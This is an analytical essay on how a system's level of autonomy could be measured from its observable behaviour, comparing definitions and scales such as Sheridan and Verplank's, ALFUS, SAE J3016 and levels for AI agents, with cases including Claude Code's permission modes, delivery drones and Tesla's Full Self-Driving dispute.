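# Measuring a System's Level of Autonomy from Its Observable Behaviour

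## What autonomy means and what can be observed of it

In engineering and artificial intelligence, the autonomy of a system, such as a robot, vehicle, weapon or piece of software, is the degree to which it acts without outside direction. Engineers and regulators often sort such systems into numbered or named levels that run from no autonomy to full autonomy. A system's maker usually assigns its level, based on what the system is for. An outsider who wanted to check that level by watching the system at work would first have to decide what to look for, because people use the word "autonomy" for several different things, and an observer can record evidence of only some of them.

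Boden, in *Autonomy: What Is It?* (2008), called autonomy a buzz-word and warned readers not to expect different clarifications of it to be equivalent, or even consistent. Definitions still differ. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, sorts those in use into an engineering view, on which a system operates and decides without human involvement; a computational view, on which it learns and adapts its behaviour; and a defence view, on which it carries out a planned mission and copes with surprises without outside control. A factory robot that runs unattended for a month but never learns anything would be autonomous on the engineering view but not on the computational one.

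### Automation, capability and goals

Automation is the concept closest to autonomy. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, describe it as a fixed pattern of action that a machine carries out without human intervention, whether or not the action has the desired effect. Their example is a toaster that heats every slice for the same time, even bread that burns easily. A toaster that sensed the browning and stopped at the right shade would be closer to autonomy, because it would respond to a change in its surroundings. Both toasters work without human intervention, so the absence of a person cannot be what separates automation from autonomy. The step between the two can be small and reversible. For example, a clothes dryer with a moisture sensor adapts its heat to the laundry until the owner sets a fixed heat level.

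Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish autonomy from capability, which is how well a system does a task. An AI agent (software built around an AI model that takes actions in some environment) may do very well on benchmark tests and still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Similarly, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Permission* that a person may be fully able to do a job alone and still need approval first. Another agent, whose only tool is a calculator, may have a good deal of autonomy because it runs all day in the background unsupervised.

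Autonomy is harder to separate from capability in practice than in theory. Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, describe robots that find their own way around a room but often collide or block one another, so an administrator has to free them. Each rescue is human involvement caused by poor capability. A measure that counts interventions will therefore reflect some incompetence as well as any lack of autonomy, and the count alone does not distinguish the two. Goodrich and colleagues go further and rank robots' autonomy by capability outright: one robot has a higher level of autonomy than another if it can reach the goal in every course of events in which the other can, and in some others.

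Some writers also require an autonomous system to have its own goals. Kugele and colleagues cite Luck and d'Inverno, who hold that an autonomous agent has motivations above its particular goals and can evaluate its behaviour against those motivations. By that standard, a driverless taxi that takes every destination from a passenger is probably not autonomous. Goodrich and colleagues summarise the view of Bradshaw and colleagues, who look for self-sufficiency (the ability to take care of itself) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, list goal-directed behaviour and autonomy as separate dimensions of an agent. Separating them suits measurement because an observer may be able to see that nobody tells a system how to proceed, but usually cannot see where its goal came from.

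### Independence from people and self-determination

Most of these definitions rest on two ideas. The first is that autonomy is independence from human direction, meaning people's instructions, approvals and corrections. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement, though they allow the user to be another AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's models as agents, defines autonomy more loosely as the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. The study treats this as a feature of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product all shape. One could therefore determine an agent's autonomy under Feng and colleagues' definition by reading design documents, but under Anthropic's only by observing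 how the agent is used.

The other idea is self-determination, which means that a system is autonomous to the extent that its own state, rather than anything outside it, determines what it does next. "Outside" here covers everything beyond the system's boundary, including people and the weather. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008) proposed a measure of this in *Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective*. It is roughly how much better an observer who already knows the history of the surroundings can predict the system's next state after learning its present one. The bigger the improvement, the more the system determines itself.

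A thermostat pulls the two ideas apart. The one that Goodrich and colleagues analyse has no memory and a single rule: if the room is at or above the set temperature, turn the air conditioner on, and otherwise turn it off. Given enough time and a strong enough air conditioner, every possible course of events ends with the room cool. The ratio of successful courses of events to all possible ones, which the three call fulfilment and read as a sign of how little a machine needs to rely on others, is therefore one. Once somebody has set the dial, the thermostat is as independent of people as a machine can be. Its self-determination, on the other hand, is nil, because the temperature of the room settles what it does and its own past adds nothing. (Many household thermostats switch on and off at slightly different temperatures, and between those two points the previous state does matter, a little.)

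Kugele and colleagues point out that the literature often mislabels remote-controlled drones as autonomous, although a user completely controls their flight. A drone flown by joystick has low independence because the pilot's input is frequent and fine-grained. The same drone is more independent when the user only sets a target. Self-determination is harder to assess. Even under joystick control, a stabiliser inside the drone keeps it level without the pilot's help, so the drone's own readings of tilt and speed help determine what the motors do from moment to moment, while the route comes almost wholly from the pilot. The assessment therefore depends on whether one looks at the motors or the route. It also depends on where one draws the system's boundary, since a drone and its pilot, taken together, are fairly self-determining. Bertschinger and colleagues began by taking the boundary between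 system and environment for granted, but found it more problematic than it seemed.

A robotaxi passenger names a destination, and the car drives there without anyone steering. The car is highly independent of people in driving, but not in choosing music if the passenger still picks the playlist. Kugele and colleagues conclude that autonomy belongs to single functions and only loosely to whole machines. SAE, the engineering society that publishes the best-known scale of driving automation, likewise advises against the phrase "autonomous vehicle". The car has a moderate degree of self-determination, meaning that its behaviour depends partly on its own internal state and partly on its surroundings. A red light or a pedestrian determines its next move almost regardless of that state, but the state includes the planned route and any stored record of a cyclist now hidden behind a van. The surroundings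 would probably account for more of the driving on a busy street than on an empty one, even if the car itself were unchanged.

An alarm clock is a harder case because it does well on both ideas of autonomy but is still automation in the same sense as a toaster. Kugele and colleagues concede that a clock set once, or never, technically reaches the upper levels of their scale because it needs no further input. It also rings according to its own count of the hours, whatever happens in the bedroom. To exclude such devices, a measure must also include something else, such as the range of situations a system can deal with.

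### What a system could do, may do and does

Even when autonomy means independence from people, "How autonomous is it?" can mean three things. Capacity for autonomy is what a system could do without human help if people let it. Granted autonomy is what its makers, users or permissions allow it to do without asking. Exercised autonomy is what it actually does without human involvement in a given period of use. Capacity for autonomy is narrower than capability, because a system may do excellent work when a person gives it each step but make no progress alone.

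Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates the distinction. It reads files, edits them and runs commands on a user's computer, and a permission mode determines which of these actions need the user's approval. *Choose a permission mode*, a page in the product's documentation, lists several modes. In Manual mode, reading is the only thing the agent can do without approval. In acceptEdits mode, it can also edit files and use common filesystem commands, such as moving and copying. In auto mode, it can do nearly everything without approval, while a second model checks its actions in the background.

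A user may ask an agent to repair a program that fails a test. In Manual mode, the agent reads the code, works out a change and stops for approval, then stops again before running the test. In acceptEdits mode, it makes the change without asking but stops before running the test. In auto mode, it can edit, test and try again until the test passes. If the model is the same in all three modes, its capacity is constant and only the autonomy it is granted changes. The autonomy it exercises varies separately. A user in auto mode may interrupt halfway, or the agent may stop to ask which of two repairs the user prefers. A user in Manual mode who only wants an explanation of the code may never see an approval prompt, in which case the agent works alone after the first request even though this mode grants it the least autonomy.

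The same separation appears in real use. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. When Anthropic published those figures in February 2026, manual approval was the default. Auto mode has since become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so anyone who had classified the product by its default setting would now have to reclassify it.

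Zheng and colleagues base a procedure on the difference between the autonomy an agent is capable of and the autonomy it is allowed. A reviewer first assesses what the agent can do, which sets an upper bound, and then picks an allowed level at or below it according to risk, accountability and how easily people can reverse the agent's actions. The autonomy an agent exercises may not stay within these limits, since Pittman warns that behaviour at run time can fall below or rise above the level the designers stated. A record of behaviour shows the minimum a system can do, because the system was able to do whatever it has done unaided, but not the maximum. Anthropic concludes from its own data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise.

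### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about autonomy comes in four kinds. They differ in how much inside access one needs, and the list runs from most to least.

- Stated intent is the maker's account of what the system is for and who does what while it runs. The full version sits in design documents; outsiders get the manual or the advertisement.
- Code and permissions show what the system can do without stopping for a person. Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score the orchestration code that runs an agent against a taxonomy. Nobody has to set the agent to work on a task, which saves the cost and the risk of doing so.
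- Records of human-machine interaction hold the prompts, approvals, corrections and takeovers from actual use. They bear directly on exercised autonomy.
- A bystander can see the system's outward actions, such as the path of a vehicle or the messages from an account, with no view of anybody who may be giving orders.

Observable behaviour means actions and interactions that someone can record without access to code, internal states or design documents. It includes both what the maker's logs record and what a bystander can see, which can differ greatly. For example, a robotaxi might stop at a fallen branch, wait forty seconds and drive around it. If a remote worker sent the car a hint during the wait, the maker can find that in the logs, but a bystander can't tell because the wait looks the same with or without a hint.

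Even a model's developer has an incomplete view of the agents that run on it. Anthropic can follow a whole session of Claude Code, but when other companies build agents on its models, it sees only single actions and has no reliable way to join them into sessions. An agent that appears to run alone may have a person checking its output later. Anthropic used a Claude model to classify these actions and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way, but manual checks showed that the model sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic can therefore overestimate or underestimate an agent's autonomy, and it cannot fully correct for these errors even though it holds the logs.

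Self-determination is even harder to establish from behaviour, because it concerns internal states. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, studied small artificial agents that had evolved to solve a navigation task. Successful agents would look equally intelligent from outside, yet their internal networks differed: in some, signals ran one way from sensors to motors, and in others they looped back. Passive observation records a system without changing it or its surroundings, whereas probing deliberately changes its inputs, surroundings or links and records the response. Albantakis notes that the two methods can give significantly different assessments of how far an agent's internal states determine its behaviour. A bystander can do some probing, such as putting an obstacle in a robot's path, but cannot set the robot's memory to a chosen state and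 see what follows.

### Reasons not to rely on the maker's word

Asking the maker how autonomous a system is is often sensible. But Pittman objects that existing measures require knowledge of a system's goals, mission and triggers for action, which is available during design and testing but seldom afterwards. The first consequence is that systems are harder to compare. For example, a city choosing between two delivery robots has a label from each maker, but the makers may not have applied the same rules.

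Observing a system's behaviour is also a way to check its autonomy label, because the design documents would not show that the label is wrong. The people around a system may not be ready to help if it needs more help than its label implies, and they may supervise it too lightly if it does more on its own.

The last use is recognising an unknown system, which matters most in defence. When a drone crosses a border, the defender has no documentation for it. Jamming its radio link may stop it if a pilot is flying it but do little if it is steering itself, so the defender needs to estimate its autonomy while it is still in the air. Pittman's own proposal, which compares a system's actions with those of a human, is an attempt to measure autonomy under these conditions, using only what a bystander can observe.

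## Levels of autonomy and why they are hard to define

Attempts to measure a system's autonomy usually produce a level, such as "level 3 of 5". Assigning a level implies that the levels have an agreed order and that two systems at the same level are alike in some important respect, which varies from scale to scale.

### Four scales

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance with varying amounts of help from a computer. Their ten levels describe how a person and a computer can divide a decision. Later writers usually shorten the original three-page table to something like this:

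1. The person does everything unaided.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it judges that it should.
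10. It decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants.

Up to level 4, the person makes the choice. If the operator does not respond, a level 5 machine waits, while a level 6 machine goes ahead. At levels 7, 8 and 9, the machine has the same control over the task, and only its reporting differs.

A scale based only on independence from humans would rank an alarm clock near the top. Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) has extra axes to deal with such devices. A working group under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began developing it in 2003, mostly with military robots in mind. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) gives the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash but does not deserve a high level just for that. The framework therefore scores a machine from 0 to 10 on human independence,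 mission complexity and environmental complexity. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and the amount of planning during the mission. For environmental complexity, one proposal is to divide the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would be correct. An empty field, where every move is correct, scores 1, and a place with no correct move scores infinity.

In ALFUS, the level of autonomy is the score on the human independence axis, and the other two axes give its context. Level 0 is remote control. At level 1, a person makes the decisions, sets waypoints and interacts with the machine 66% to 95% of the time. At level 4, the person approves decisions, sets tactical goals and interacts with the machine 36% to 65% of the time. At level 7, the machine informs people, who set only strategic goals and interact with it 6% to 35% of the time. At level 10, human interaction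 approaches zero. Users of the framework define the levels in between.

SAE's scale for driving features has six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 1 the feature either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the feature drives by itself, but a person must take over when alerted. A level 4 feature needs no one to take over within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds it is designed for. A level 5 feature has no such limits. The carmaker assigns the level based on the feature's design.

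Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the work while the agent helps on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice while it leads the work. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot go on alone, for example because it needs a password or a signature for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, writing the same economic report at all five levels. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants from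 the report, whereas at level 4 it picks a format and asks for a yes or no.

### What arithmetic a level permits

Numbers on a nominal scale are only names, like bus route numbers. We can count how many systems have each number and find the most common one, but the average of routes 4 and 10 means nothing. The order of the numbers also matters on an ordinal scale, as with finishing places in a race, so we can rank one system above another and find the median. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured, so we can subtract and average the values. We can say that one value is twice another only if the scale also has a true zero, as the share of a mission that a person spends intervening does and degrees Celsius do not.

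Levels of autonomy are ordinal at best, and an ordinal scale doesn't fix the size of the step between levels. Comparisons of mean levels can therefore depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one fleet has three robots at level 3, and another has two at level 2 and one at level 4, the top level. The means are 3 and about 2.7, so the first fleet has the higher mean. If the top level were numbered 10 instead, the robots' order would not change, but the second fleet's mean would rise to about 4.7, above the first's. The medians are 3 and 2 under both numberings, so the first fleet has the higher median in either case.

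Huang and colleagues still use averages. They score each subtask on several metrics, weight the scores and average upwards until the whole mission has a score. In their example, a robot's move to a standoff position scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2, so the result is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. They divide by the number of metrics instead of the total weight of 2.2, so a subtask with two perfect 10s would score 11. They concede that the gaps between neighbouring levels may be unequal, and that a single index for all three axes would probably oversimplify. They also suggest using the lowest score where one weakness limits everything else, such as poor perception in a robot with sophisticated tactics. The lowest score is safer than a mean because it only requires the levels to be ranked, not evenly spaced.

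Even the ranking of agents by autonomy can depend on which behaviour one measures. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, agent and user communicate most at level 2. Ranking agents by how rarely they exchange messages with their users could therefore place a level 1 agent, which sits idle until called, above a level 2 agent that does far more of the work.

### Where a single level breaks down

Most machines perform several functions at once, and each function can have its own level of autonomy. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) quote a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that describes a mission as a changing set of functions, many of them simultaneous, each of which people and computers can divide differently. Some scales avoid this problem by leaving functions out. For example, a six-level drone scale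 reproduced in *Autonomy levels*, a robotics course page on roboticlab.eu, covers flight and collision avoidance but not what the drone does when it arrives. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, offers a more general answer by grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This gives a system four levels instead of one, so a regulator who needs a single label still has to pick a function, presumably the one that can do the most harm.

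The level also changes with the task and the surroundings. A robot mower may need no help on a flat lawn but constant help on a slope. The usual solution is to state the conditions along with the level, as SAE does with the operational design domain. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) treats the range of conditions as part of autonomy itself, so a car that can finish a trip unaided both on a clear highway and in dense city traffic is more autonomous than one that can do so only on the highway. Huang and colleagues left open whether levels should be absolute or relative to a context. They ask whether an ant has the same level as a robot if both operate without help. It does if the level measures only independence from humans, which is why they want the context reported as well.

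People often expect one number to cover independence, skill and the difficulty of the work. An evaluator can instead score each separately, as ALFUS does, or limit the scale to independence and measure the rest elsewhere. The Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential model, as described by roboticlab.eu, takes the second approach. Under this model, a robot that operates without help gets the same level whether it completes its mission or fails completely. This sounds odd, but it makes clear that the level does not measure competence.

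The cut-off points between levels of autonomy are conventions. A robot moves into a different ALFUS band when its operator's share of the mission goes from 35% to 36%, although nothing happens to the robot itself at that point. Huang and colleagues let each programme choose the range that counts as "shared" control, such as a person doing 45% to 55% of the work. Levels can still be useful, since speed limits and voting ages are conventions too.

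An assessor should therefore set the cut-offs before seeing the results and publish the underlying percentages, so that others can apply different cut-offs.

### The argument against levels

These replies repair the levels, whereas Bradshaw and colleagues think the idea of levels is itself mistaken. They start from their distinction between self-sufficiency, which is what a machine can do alone, and self-directedness, which is what people let it do alone. Early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA allowed, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. The opposite case is a machine that people leave alone in a situation beyond its abilities. The rover is more self-sufficient and the other machine is more self-directed, so nothing about the machines justifies ranking one above the other on a single scale.

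Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that autonomy describes how the machine, the work and the situation interact, rather than a property of the machine itself. A home thermostat works well on its own in a house, but it was never meant for the outdoors in Antarctica. If they are right, there is no fact about a machine's level of autonomy unless the situation is specified.

Their remaining complaint is that levels misdirect engineering. People who think of autonomy in levels tend to see each higher level as progress, so they try to remove the person when they should be building a machine that the person can understand and redirect. Automating part of a job also changes the rest of it. For example, someone who used to do a household task now has to set goals for a robot and monitor it, which takes different skills. The Defense Science Board's task force unanimously found definitions of levels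 irrelevant to the real problems and recommended that the Pentagon stop debating them.

This last complaint is persuasive against using levels to plan development, but weaker against using them to classify systems. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and never intended their list as design guidance. Much of the later dispute is also about design. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that levels predict human performance well enough to guide designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach with both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, would add descriptions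 of how people respond to each level.

The points about dimensions and situations do apply to classification. They mean that no single level can describe a whole machine in every situation, but a level can still describe one function, in one sense of autonomy, under stated conditions.

### Why people still use levels

Huang and colleagues report that military users had struggled for years to find a common way of stating how much autonomy they needed, and wanted one that decision makers could easily understand. A buyer who asks for "at least level 4" only needs the levels to be ranked, which an ordinal scale does. Regulators have a similar need because they either grant or refuse a permit, even if autonomy is gradual.

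Researchers also use levels for comparison. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment that compared several ways of dividing one control task between a person and a computer. Earlier studies had usually given each task entirely to one or the other. Users can also learn their own role from a level. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of AI agents misunderstood when they needed to take over. A level named for the user's role, such as "approver", would have helped those users more than a numerical score such as 6.3.

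### A delivery drone on two scales

A drone, for example, might deliver parcels in a quiet suburb. An operator gives it an address, and it plans a route, avoids obstacles and flies there alone. Above the garden, it sends the operator a photograph and waits for approval to release the parcel. The round trip takes 20 minutes. The release takes one of those minutes, and the operator spends half of it checking the photograph.

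Under ALFUS, a single vehicle that does limited planning on the way has a mission complexity of about 4. A suburb in calm weather, where things move in fairly simple ways, has an environmental complexity of about 4. Human independence is harder to score. The operator is involved for 2.5% of the trip, which is below the band for level 7 and suggests a higher level, but the drone needs approval, which is typical of level 4.

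Scoring the subtasks separately, as Huang and colleagues recommend, removes the conflict. The flight involves nobody and scores about 10, although a strict assessor might deduct a point because a level 10 machine also negotiates with people. The release needs approval and involves the operator for half of its duration, so it scores 4 on both counts. Averaging the two scores gives 7, the level at which a machine informs people and carries on, but the drone never behaves that way during the trip.

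The drone is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the operator only steps in to approve a consequential action. However, they also describe an agent as having low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Whether that applies to the drone depends on what counts as an action, since it makes thousands of steering corrections without asking but asks for approval on every delivery. Molina's scale has the same ambiguity, because a system that needs confirmation for each action is only at level 3 of 5.

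The drone's level on Feng and colleagues' scale also depends on powers the operator may never use. An operator who can tell the drone to try the porch instead is closer to a consultant, at level 3, and one who can take over the controls is closer to a collaborator, at level 2. A log of 500 approvals and nothing else would look the same whether the operator had either of these powers or could only approve.

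The release scores 4 on both scales, but the match is a coincidence. ALFUS has six levels above 4, while Feng and colleagues' scale has one. Converting the scores to 40% and 80% would not make them comparable, because neither scale has equal steps. Changes to the deployment also affect the two scales differently. If the company moves the drone to a crowded city centre, its environmental complexity on ALFUS might rise to 7, but its level under Feng and colleagues stays the same as long as the operator's role does. If the company drops the approval step, human independence during the release rises at once, but the drone would reach Feng and colleagues' level 5 only if the operator also lost every means of intervening except the off-switch.

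## Design intent as the basis for assigning a level

One way to assign a system's level of autonomy is to ask its designers what they expect people to do while it runs. A log of 500 approvals does not show whether a drone's operator could also have taken over the controls, but the drone's maker knows. SAE takes this approach in J3016, its standard for driving automation, and rejects measuring the level by tests.

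### How SAE assigns a level

SAE classifies driving features by how they divide the work between people and the system. The main job is the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to other traffic, but not choosing the destination. The other job is the fallback, which begins when something in the car fails or the car is about to leave its operational design domain. A person or the system must then either keep driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped on the road shoulder with its hazard lights on.

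Levels 3 and 4 differ in who performs the fallback. At level 3 it is a person, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user, while at level 4 it is the feature, and anyone in the car is just a passenger. These roles depend on how the system is designed to be used, regardless of what people actually do. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead still has the role of driver.

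Section 8.2 of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) states in its heading that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. The text below adds that, as a practical matter, nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify or verify a feature's level. If the difficulty of testing is the only reason to rely on intent, then intent is a substitute for a measurement we would prefer to have, but if the level is the intent itself, even a perfect test of the car's behaviour would not measure the level.

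The next edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), keeps section 8.2 almost word for word, except that a test driver now intervenes to "maintain operation" of an unfinished car, rather than to "maintain safe operation" as in the 2018 text. The 2021 edition also includes a flow chart for finding a feature's level, with a note that the information it requires "cannot be empirically derived". SAE publishes the standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2021 edition is still the latest, but work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

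SAE also calls its levels nominal and rules out fractions such as level 2.5. The levels are ordered in that higher-level features do more jobs, but SAE's point is that a higher level does not imply greater merit or sophistication. For example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build.

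### The argument for design intent

SAE does not set out its reasons as a single argument, but they fit together roughly as follows:

1. A level tells people in advance what they have to do while a feature is on.
2. What they have to do matters most in rare failures.
3. No finite set of tests covers all of those failures.
4. The level must therefore come from the maker's intent.

Two cars, one with a level 3 highway feature and one with a level 4 feature, could drive identically for a year until a radar sensor fails in each. The level 3 car would alert the person in the driver's seat, slow down and keep driving for several seconds until that person took over. The level 4 car would pull onto the shoulder and park. A person could safely sleep through the failure in the level 4 car but would be in serious danger in the level 3 car. Observing the cars for that year would not have revealed this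 difference, which the people inside needed to know about before their first trip.

People clearly need to know their role in advance, which is a reason to want an accurate label. Even a sincere maker can assign the wrong level. If a passenger falls asleep because the manual describes the car as level 4, and the car then needs help, the maker's good intentions don't make the passenger any safer.

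SAE's argument is most convincing at the boundary between levels 3 and 4, where the claim about rare failures is right. It is weaker at lower levels. At level 2 the driver has to watch the road constantly because the feature cannot recognise some events, some of which may be quite ordinary. If a driver has to correct a car ten times an hour, an observer can learn within an afternoon that the feature is not reliably doing the whole driving task.

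To be 95% confident that a car performs at least 999 in every 1,000 fallbacks without help, an evaluator would need to see about 3,000 fallbacks without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 and fallbacks were independent, the chance of seeing no failures in that many would be just under 5%. If the car needs a fallback once every 10,000 km, the evaluator has to watch 30 million km of driving, and might have to start again after a software update. Causing failures on purpose, for example by covering a sensor, would be much quicker, but it would test only the failures that somebody had thought of.

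Tests cannot prove a level, but it does not follow that design intent can. The manufacturer has not seen every rare failure either. SAE acknowledges that a manufacturer typically bases the level on what it knows from the feature's design, development and testing, so its judgement rests partly on the same kind of finite evidence.

The maker, unlike a bystander, knows how the car works inside. An engineer who knows that a second computer will take over if the first one fails has good evidence about how the car would handle a failure that has never happened. An outsider who could inspect the code and hardware might have this evidence too. The evidence is about the design, and the maker's intent adds little to it. For example, two companies may both sincerely intend to build a level 4 car when only one has installed the second computer.

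Tests are also better at refuting a level than at proving one. If a person had to rescue the car even once, the claim that it performs every fallback by itself is false. A defender of SAE's position could reply that the level was never a claim of that kind, and that it is more like the weight limit on a bridge, which engineers calculate from the design rather than by loading the bridge until it collapses. That seems right but incomplete, because engineers would lower the limit if they found cracks. A level assigned from the design may likewise need to be revised in light of how the system behaves.

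### SAE's own hard cases

SAE applies its rule to several cases in which the assigned level does not match the observed behaviour. In one, a test driver supervises a car with an unfinished level 4 feature and intervenes when necessary. An observer would see a person doing the job of a level 2 driver, but SAE considers it incorrect to classify the feature as level 2 on that basis alone, because the finished product will not need the driver.

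One argument for assigning levels by design intent is that otherwise every level 4 feature would start as level 2 and jump to level 4 when the test driver got out, even if nothing about the car had changed. But levels are meant to let people know their role in advance, and here the label fails to do that. Anyone in a level 4 car is supposed to be a passenger, yet the test driver has to watch the road. SAE could answer that test drivers get their instructions from their employer and that levels are for the eventual customers. If so, the level describes a future product, and a regulator can't use it to determine who is responsible for avoiding a cyclist today.

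The case of the sleeping user supports SAE's approach much better. Someone in the driver's seat of a car with a level 3 feature has improperly fallen asleep and would not respond to an alert. SAE still counts this person as the fallback-ready user, and the feature as level 3. If the level depended on behaviour, the car would look like level 4 for as long as its user slept and nothing failed. A log of the trip would show three hours without any intervention, which is a lot of exercised autonomy, but the lack of intervention here is a sign of neglect. The sleeping user still has a duty to respond, and a rule that only counted interventions would not account for it.

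Poor performance does not automatically change the level either. In SAE's example, a level 5 feature remains level 5 when it comes to a particular road it cannot handle. In March 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, which classes its cars as level 4, tried to go the wrong way on a Houston carpool lane, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In April, one drove into floodwater. Under SAE's rule, these more serious failures are also defects in a level 4 feature and do not make it level 3. This is reasonable, because a person in the back seat of the flooded car had no more of a driver's role than before. But it also means that the level does not show how often such failures happen.

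SAE's treatment of remote help is harder to reconcile with design intent. It distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, and SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support among the main changes in the current edition. A level 4 car might stop for a large object in its lane. A person elsewhere sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go ahead. This is remote assistance, and the car is still level 4 because it does all of the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or performs the fallback in real time.

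In section 8.1 of both editions, SAE concludes that a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is level 3, not level 4. Whether a feature relies on somebody depends partly on how it operates. If the maker planned the arrangement, the design documents would show it. But suppose the maker intended a level 4 feature, and its remote staff ended up performing a fallback every week. The feature would be a defective level 4 under the rule about poor performance, but level 3 under the rule about remote help. The maker's intent is the same in either case, so it does not determine the level. Someone has to examine the records and judge whether the repeated defects amount to reliance.

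SAE does not give a number for this, but its wording allows for one because it says only that deficiencies do not "automatically" change a level. Its definitions also depend on more than intent. To explain why a feature can't be both level 3 and level 4, SAE asks whether the feature can perform the fallback whenever necessary or relies on a driver at least sometimes. This question concerns the feature's capacity for autonomy, so a maker can answer it wrongly, and operating records can show the error.

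### The dispute over Tesla's Full Self-Driving

People can also disagree about what the maker intends. In 2020 Tesla began letting selected owners try a test version of Full Self-Driving that could steer, turn and stop on city streets while the owner supervised. California required a permit to test features at level 3 or above, and other statutes that classify systems by intent also attach legal consequences to the level. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that the feature was level 2 and would still be level 2 in its final release.

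William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer specialising in automated driving safety, argued in 2021 that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was really level 4. They relied on Tesla's stated aims, since the company had long promised cars that would drive themselves without supervision. In their view, owners were in effect test drivers for an unfinished level 4 product. SAE's rule about test cars supports their argument, since under it a level 4 feature does not become level 2 just because somebody has to supervise it during development.

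Both sides could therefore appeal to design intent, and the standard does not clearly support either. SAE ties the level to the "production design intent", but it is unclear which product this means when a company keeps updating the same cars. Tesla's city-streets feature was level 2 if the product was the feature as Tesla described it to California, but level 4 if the feature was an early version of the driverless car Tesla had promised. A company also has a reason to emphasise the driver's duties to regulators and the car's abilities to buyers, so an outsider who wants to know its intent has to decide which statements to believe.

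Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor whose work SAE cites in the standard, distinguishes a feature's aspirational level from its functional level. The aspirational level is what its developer hopes it will become, and the functional level reflects how the feature and the person divide the driving now. A supervised prototype can therefore be level 4 in aspiration and level 2 in function. Under this distinction, Widen and Koopman could be right about Tesla's ambitions while Tesla was right about what drivers had to do.

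I think this is the most useful distinction in the dispute, but it gives up much of SAE's position.

SAE allows each feature only one level and says not to demote a test car to level 2, but assigning a functional level does demote it. Assigning a functional level also requires evidence other than the developer's intentions, such as the instructions drivers receive and records of how often they intervene.

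In late 2026 the two levels belong to two different Tesla products. In the United States, the version owners use is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and is still level 2. The driver is responsible at all times, although some owners use the software for 95% of their trips (TechSpot, 2026, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*). In Europe, Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in October after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The new name fits level 2 better, but the driver's duties did not change with it.

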